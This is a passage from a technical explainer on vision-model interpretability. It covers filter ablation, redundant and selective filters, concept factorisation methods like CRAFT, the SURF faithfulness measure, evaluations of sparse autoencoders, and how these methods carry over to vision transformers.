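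The collar's share of the score can be measured by replacing the filter's feature map with the one from the photograph with the collar edited out, which lowers the score by 1 point. A heatmap for this filter alone would also help, since the collar and the grass are in different places. Neither method makes it safe to delete the filter. The same was true of the filter that responded to both watermarks and a puma's whiskers.

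### Two filters that cover for each other

Suppose two filters both detect stripes, each has an activation of 4 on a photograph of a zebra, and the head computes

$$y = 10 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(10 - 2.5\,(A_1 + A_2)\big)$$

| Filters left in place | $A_1 + A_2$ | "Zebra" score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 10 |
| Only filter 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Only filter 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing either filter alone doesn't change the score, but removing both destroys it. The gradients are also zero, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. Only Shapley values and integrated gradients assign the filters any importance, as in the earlier head where either of two filters was enough.

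Ablation misses the effect of a duplicated filter only if the later layers also saturate. If the head were $y = 1.25\,(A_1 + A_2)$, the score would again be 10, but removing either filter would lower it to 5. Redundancy therefore can't hide a filter's effect on the class score at the last layer of a network with global average pooling and a linear classifier.

Two filters that match the same concept can still hide each other's effect on accuracy. If "horse" scores 4, the linear head classifies the animal as a zebra with both filters (10 to 4) or only one (5 to 4), but not without either. Measuring only accuracy would therefore show no change from removing one filter. Removing the filter whose loss does the most damage at each step, as in the ablation study, could overlook both. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 filters would take 130,816 ablations, so it is more practical to remove all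 the filters that match the same concept together.

Real networks contain such candidates. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, "airplane" and "head" were each matched by more than one filter. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may encourage copying. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) suggest in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that storing the same information in several places could protect a network against dropout, though it would need only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training.

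Complete redundancy doesn't seem to be the norm, however. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that, for over half of the filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. Removing the network's waterfall filter lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, but chance probably explains little of it, because random variation should also produce large gains, and the largest gains from removing a filter were slight.

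### Selective filters that don't matter

A filter can respond almost exclusively to one class without being important. Morcos and colleagues compared each filter's selectivity with how much the network's performance fell when they set that filter to zero. They measured selectivity with the ratio from the collar test, replacing the concept with the class that activates the filter most on average.

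In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm. This correlation came almost entirely from early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective filters was no more harmful than removing others. These results started the dispute over whether selective filters harm a network, and Morcos and colleagues warn that studying such filters may be misleading.

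But they measured damage over all classes together, and harm to a single class barely changes that measure, as the ski-resort filters showed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* measured damage to the worst-hit class instead, and found that removing more selective filters did more damage. A filter's overlap with a labelled concept predicted this damage less well, perhaps because a filter that detects beds helps identify several kinds of room.

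Both findings can be true, and neither justifies using selectivity to measure importance. Morcos and colleagues didn't measure selectivity for concepts, but filter 340 in the invented collar example was also selective but unimportant.

Networks with batch normalisation were more robust to ablation, and their filters were less selective, although each carried more information about the classes overall. A weak effect from a single filter is therefore less surprising in such a network.

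### Changing the unit

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input, whether it comes from a filter, a weighted combination of filters or a separately trained model. We can therefore use the same tests for all three.

Let $A(p)$ be the list of all filters' activations at position $p$. We write it approximately as a sum of patterns $v_j$, each present with strength $c_j(p)$:

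$$A(p) \approx \sum_j c_j(p)\,v_j$$

If the class score is linear in the activations, with the same weights $w$ at every position, pattern $j$ contributes

$$C_j = (w \cdot v_j) \sum_p c_j(p)$$

When each pattern contains just one filter, this is the filter's ordinary contribution. The alternatives differ in how they choose the patterns.

| Unit | What it keeps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Group of filters | Each filter's own score and location | We know which filters belong together |
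| Learned direction | A signed weight for every filter | One direction fits the concept in all images, and the labelled examples isolate it |
| Non-negative factorisation | A heatmap for each pattern, without labels | Activations are never negative, patterns only add, and we know how many to look for |
| Sparse autoencoder | Thousands of patterns, without labels | Only a few patterns are active at a time, and the dictionary is the right size |

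Groups are the simplest choice, but contributions inside a group can cancel, so it is worth printing each member's score next to the total.

A learned direction, such as a Net2Vec or TCAV vector, depends on its labelled examples, which need to be matched as carefully as those in the collar test. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) criticises research on these methods for paying little attention to the choice of dataset.

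#### Non-negative factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation finds the patterns and their strengths together, allowing no negative numbers in either. In this invented example with three filters, it would recover two patterns, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3).

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Filter 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Filter 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Strength of pattern (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
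| Strength of pattern (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Filter 2 is active everywhere because it belongs to both patterns. With class weights of 1, 1 and −1, the filters contribute 4, 4 and −6 points, for a score of 2. The patterns contribute 6 and −4, which add up to the same score. Each pattern receives 2 of filter 2's 4 points, and the patterns' strengths show where each one occurs.

The answer is clear here because positions 1 and 2 each contain only one pattern. With real feature maps, different sets of patterns may fit about equally well. CRAFT, a method by Thomas Fel and colleagues, applies the factorisation repeatedly through the network to break patterns into smaller ones. It estimates each pattern's importance by sensitivity analysis, which varies the patterns' strengths and tracks how the output changes.

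In 2023, Fel and colleagues also showed that several common ways of scoring importance are optimal at the penultimate layer, the last one before a linear classifier. Contributions there add up, so the methods agree, as they did for the linear five-filter network. They all give $C_j$, and deleting patterns from the largest $C_j$ to the smallest lowers the score at least as fast as any other order. This settles how to rank a given set of patterns, but not whether they are the right ones or capture everything the classifier uses.

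### Do the patterns reproduce the output?

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test this directly. Their paper, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, treats an explanation as a small model of the classifier's last layer. For class $i$ it multiplies the strength of each concept by its stated importance $\alpha_{i,j}$ and adds:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,c_{i,j}$$

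The SURF measure compares these scores with the network's real scores over all classes. It also converts both sets into probabilities and reports the share of probability that falls on the wrong classes, with zero meaning perfect agreement.

SURF was first tested on three explanations of known quality. Its error was 0 for an explanation that copied the classifier's own weights, 0.862 for one that kept the directions but had random importances, and 0.883 for one that was entirely random. An earlier measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances because it did not use the importances. Under another earlier measure, the explanation that copied the weights agreed with the network's top class 9% of the time, and the entirely random one agreed 98% of the time.

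The next table shows results for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 object classes. Each method had five concepts per class, or 505 in total for the sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Type of concept | Probability on the wrong classes | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse patterns | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Sets of directions | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Sets of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
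| ICE | Non-negative patterns | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Non-negative patterns | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Learned directions | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Directions from singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's error is almost the same as the random explanation's, although CRAFT usually gets the top class right. Kumar and Ahuja give two main reasons for such failures. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts fit other images badly. Most also don't require the concepts to account for the whole class score.

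The test puts CRAFT at a disadvantage in one respect, because it uses importance as a multiplier, whereas CRAFT's importances measure sensitivity and needn't be on the right scale. But a wrong overall scale wouldn't change the order of the classes, and CRAFT's order had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the network's. Whether this error matters depends on the question. The competing scores matter for understanding why a photograph got its label, but an explanation could describe what raises one class score without reproducing the other hundred scores.

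The individual filters would pass this test perfectly, because in a ResNet-50 their 2,048 contributions add up to the class score, apart from the constant term. The loss of faithfulness therefore comes from reducing these contributions to a few concepts. But nobody can read 2,048 contributions for every class, and Kumar and Ahuja found that some methods hardly improved when allowed more concepts.

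Their criticism of deletion tests also applies to filters. Setting a concept to zero can produce a combination of activations that no image would cause, so the network's response may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. A feature map from an edited photograph is a more realistic replacement, though it could still be inconsistent with the maps left unchanged. SURF cannot replace ablation in earlier layers because it works only where the rest of the network is linear.

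### Tests of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to copy a layer's activations through a bottleneck of a special kind. From the activations $x$ it computes a long list of numbers $z$, called latents, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top} z + b$$

The list is usually longer than $x$, but training or the function $\sigma$ keeps most entries at zero. A common version, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest entries. Ideally, a filter that responds to both collars and bicycle chains will split into two latents, one for each.

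Tests of that hope have given results that depend heavily on the measure used. The monosemanticity score is high if a separate image encoder gives similar vectors to the images that activate a latent. Using this score, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds more single-concept units with larger dictionaries (longer lists of latents). But *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score depends strongly on the encoder. Some encoders give all images fairly similar vectors, which inflates the score.

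*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried a different remedy on a ResNet-18, using 16,384 latents with 16 active at a time. Giving more weight in training to dimensions with high semantic consistency made the latents more consistent. Because the paper used semantic consistency both to guide training and to measure the result, this is only weak evidence that the latents match human concepts.

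Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare latents with human labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, for photographs of birds with labelled attributes and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each label, they looked for the single latent, or set of up to three, whose activity best matched it.

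They also made pairs of images that differ in one property, for example by using an image editor to change a bird's breast from solid to spotted or to remove an umbrella from a street. If the "spotted" latents switch on in a net 50% of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in a net 30%, the response score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With untrained autoencoders or random activations, the response score fell almost to zero, as it should. The average monosemanticity score hardly changed, but its inventors didn't design it to rate a whole autoencoder.

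Sets of latents matched the labels better than single latents for every type of autoencoder, so a concept can be spread across several latents, just as it can across several filters. Klotz and colleagues list the related failures: one concept can split into several latents, a general latent can miss cases that a specialised one covers, and concepts that often occur together can merge. They count a set as active if any of its latents is active. That suits a concept with several variants, but if the concept is a striped belly and the set combines a latent for stripes with one for bellies, it also responds to a striped wing.

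Autoencoders that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on the birds, matching improved as dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In the scenes, three of the four types of autoencoder also responded less well at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries. Even these recovered less than a linear classifier trained directly on the original activations, so a missing latent does not prove that the concept is missing from the activations.

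None of these scores involves a class, so they test only what the latents encode.

### What carries over to vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Taking the same entry from every patch's list gives a grid like a feature map, so the formulas for Grad-CAM weights, contributions and ablation still work, but their interpretation changes in several ways.

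In a vision transformer, a number stored at one patch comes from attention layers that mix information between patches, not from a filter that slides over a small neighbourhood, so it may describe something on the other side of the picture. In many designs, the class score depends only on the last layer's output at an extra position, the class token. The gradients at the picture patches in that output are then zero, so Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer.

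Activations can also be negative. A unit at zero is then not necessarily inactive, so a mean or an edited photograph is a better baseline for ablation. A unit with a positive weight can also subtract from the heatmap. ICE and CRAFT can't factorise negative activations, so Kumar and Ahuja had to leave both out when they tested a transformer that estimates people's ages. They could run the sparse autoencoder, but its explanations differed from the network's own estimates by 3.67 years on average.

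A sparse autoencoder can help with this, as it did for TEXTER. Its latents are zero or positive in the usual designs, so it again makes sense to ask whether a unit is active. The autoencoder preserves location only if it processes patches separately. Klotz and colleagues used one list of numbers for the whole image, so their latents can indicate that a spotted breast is present but not where it is.
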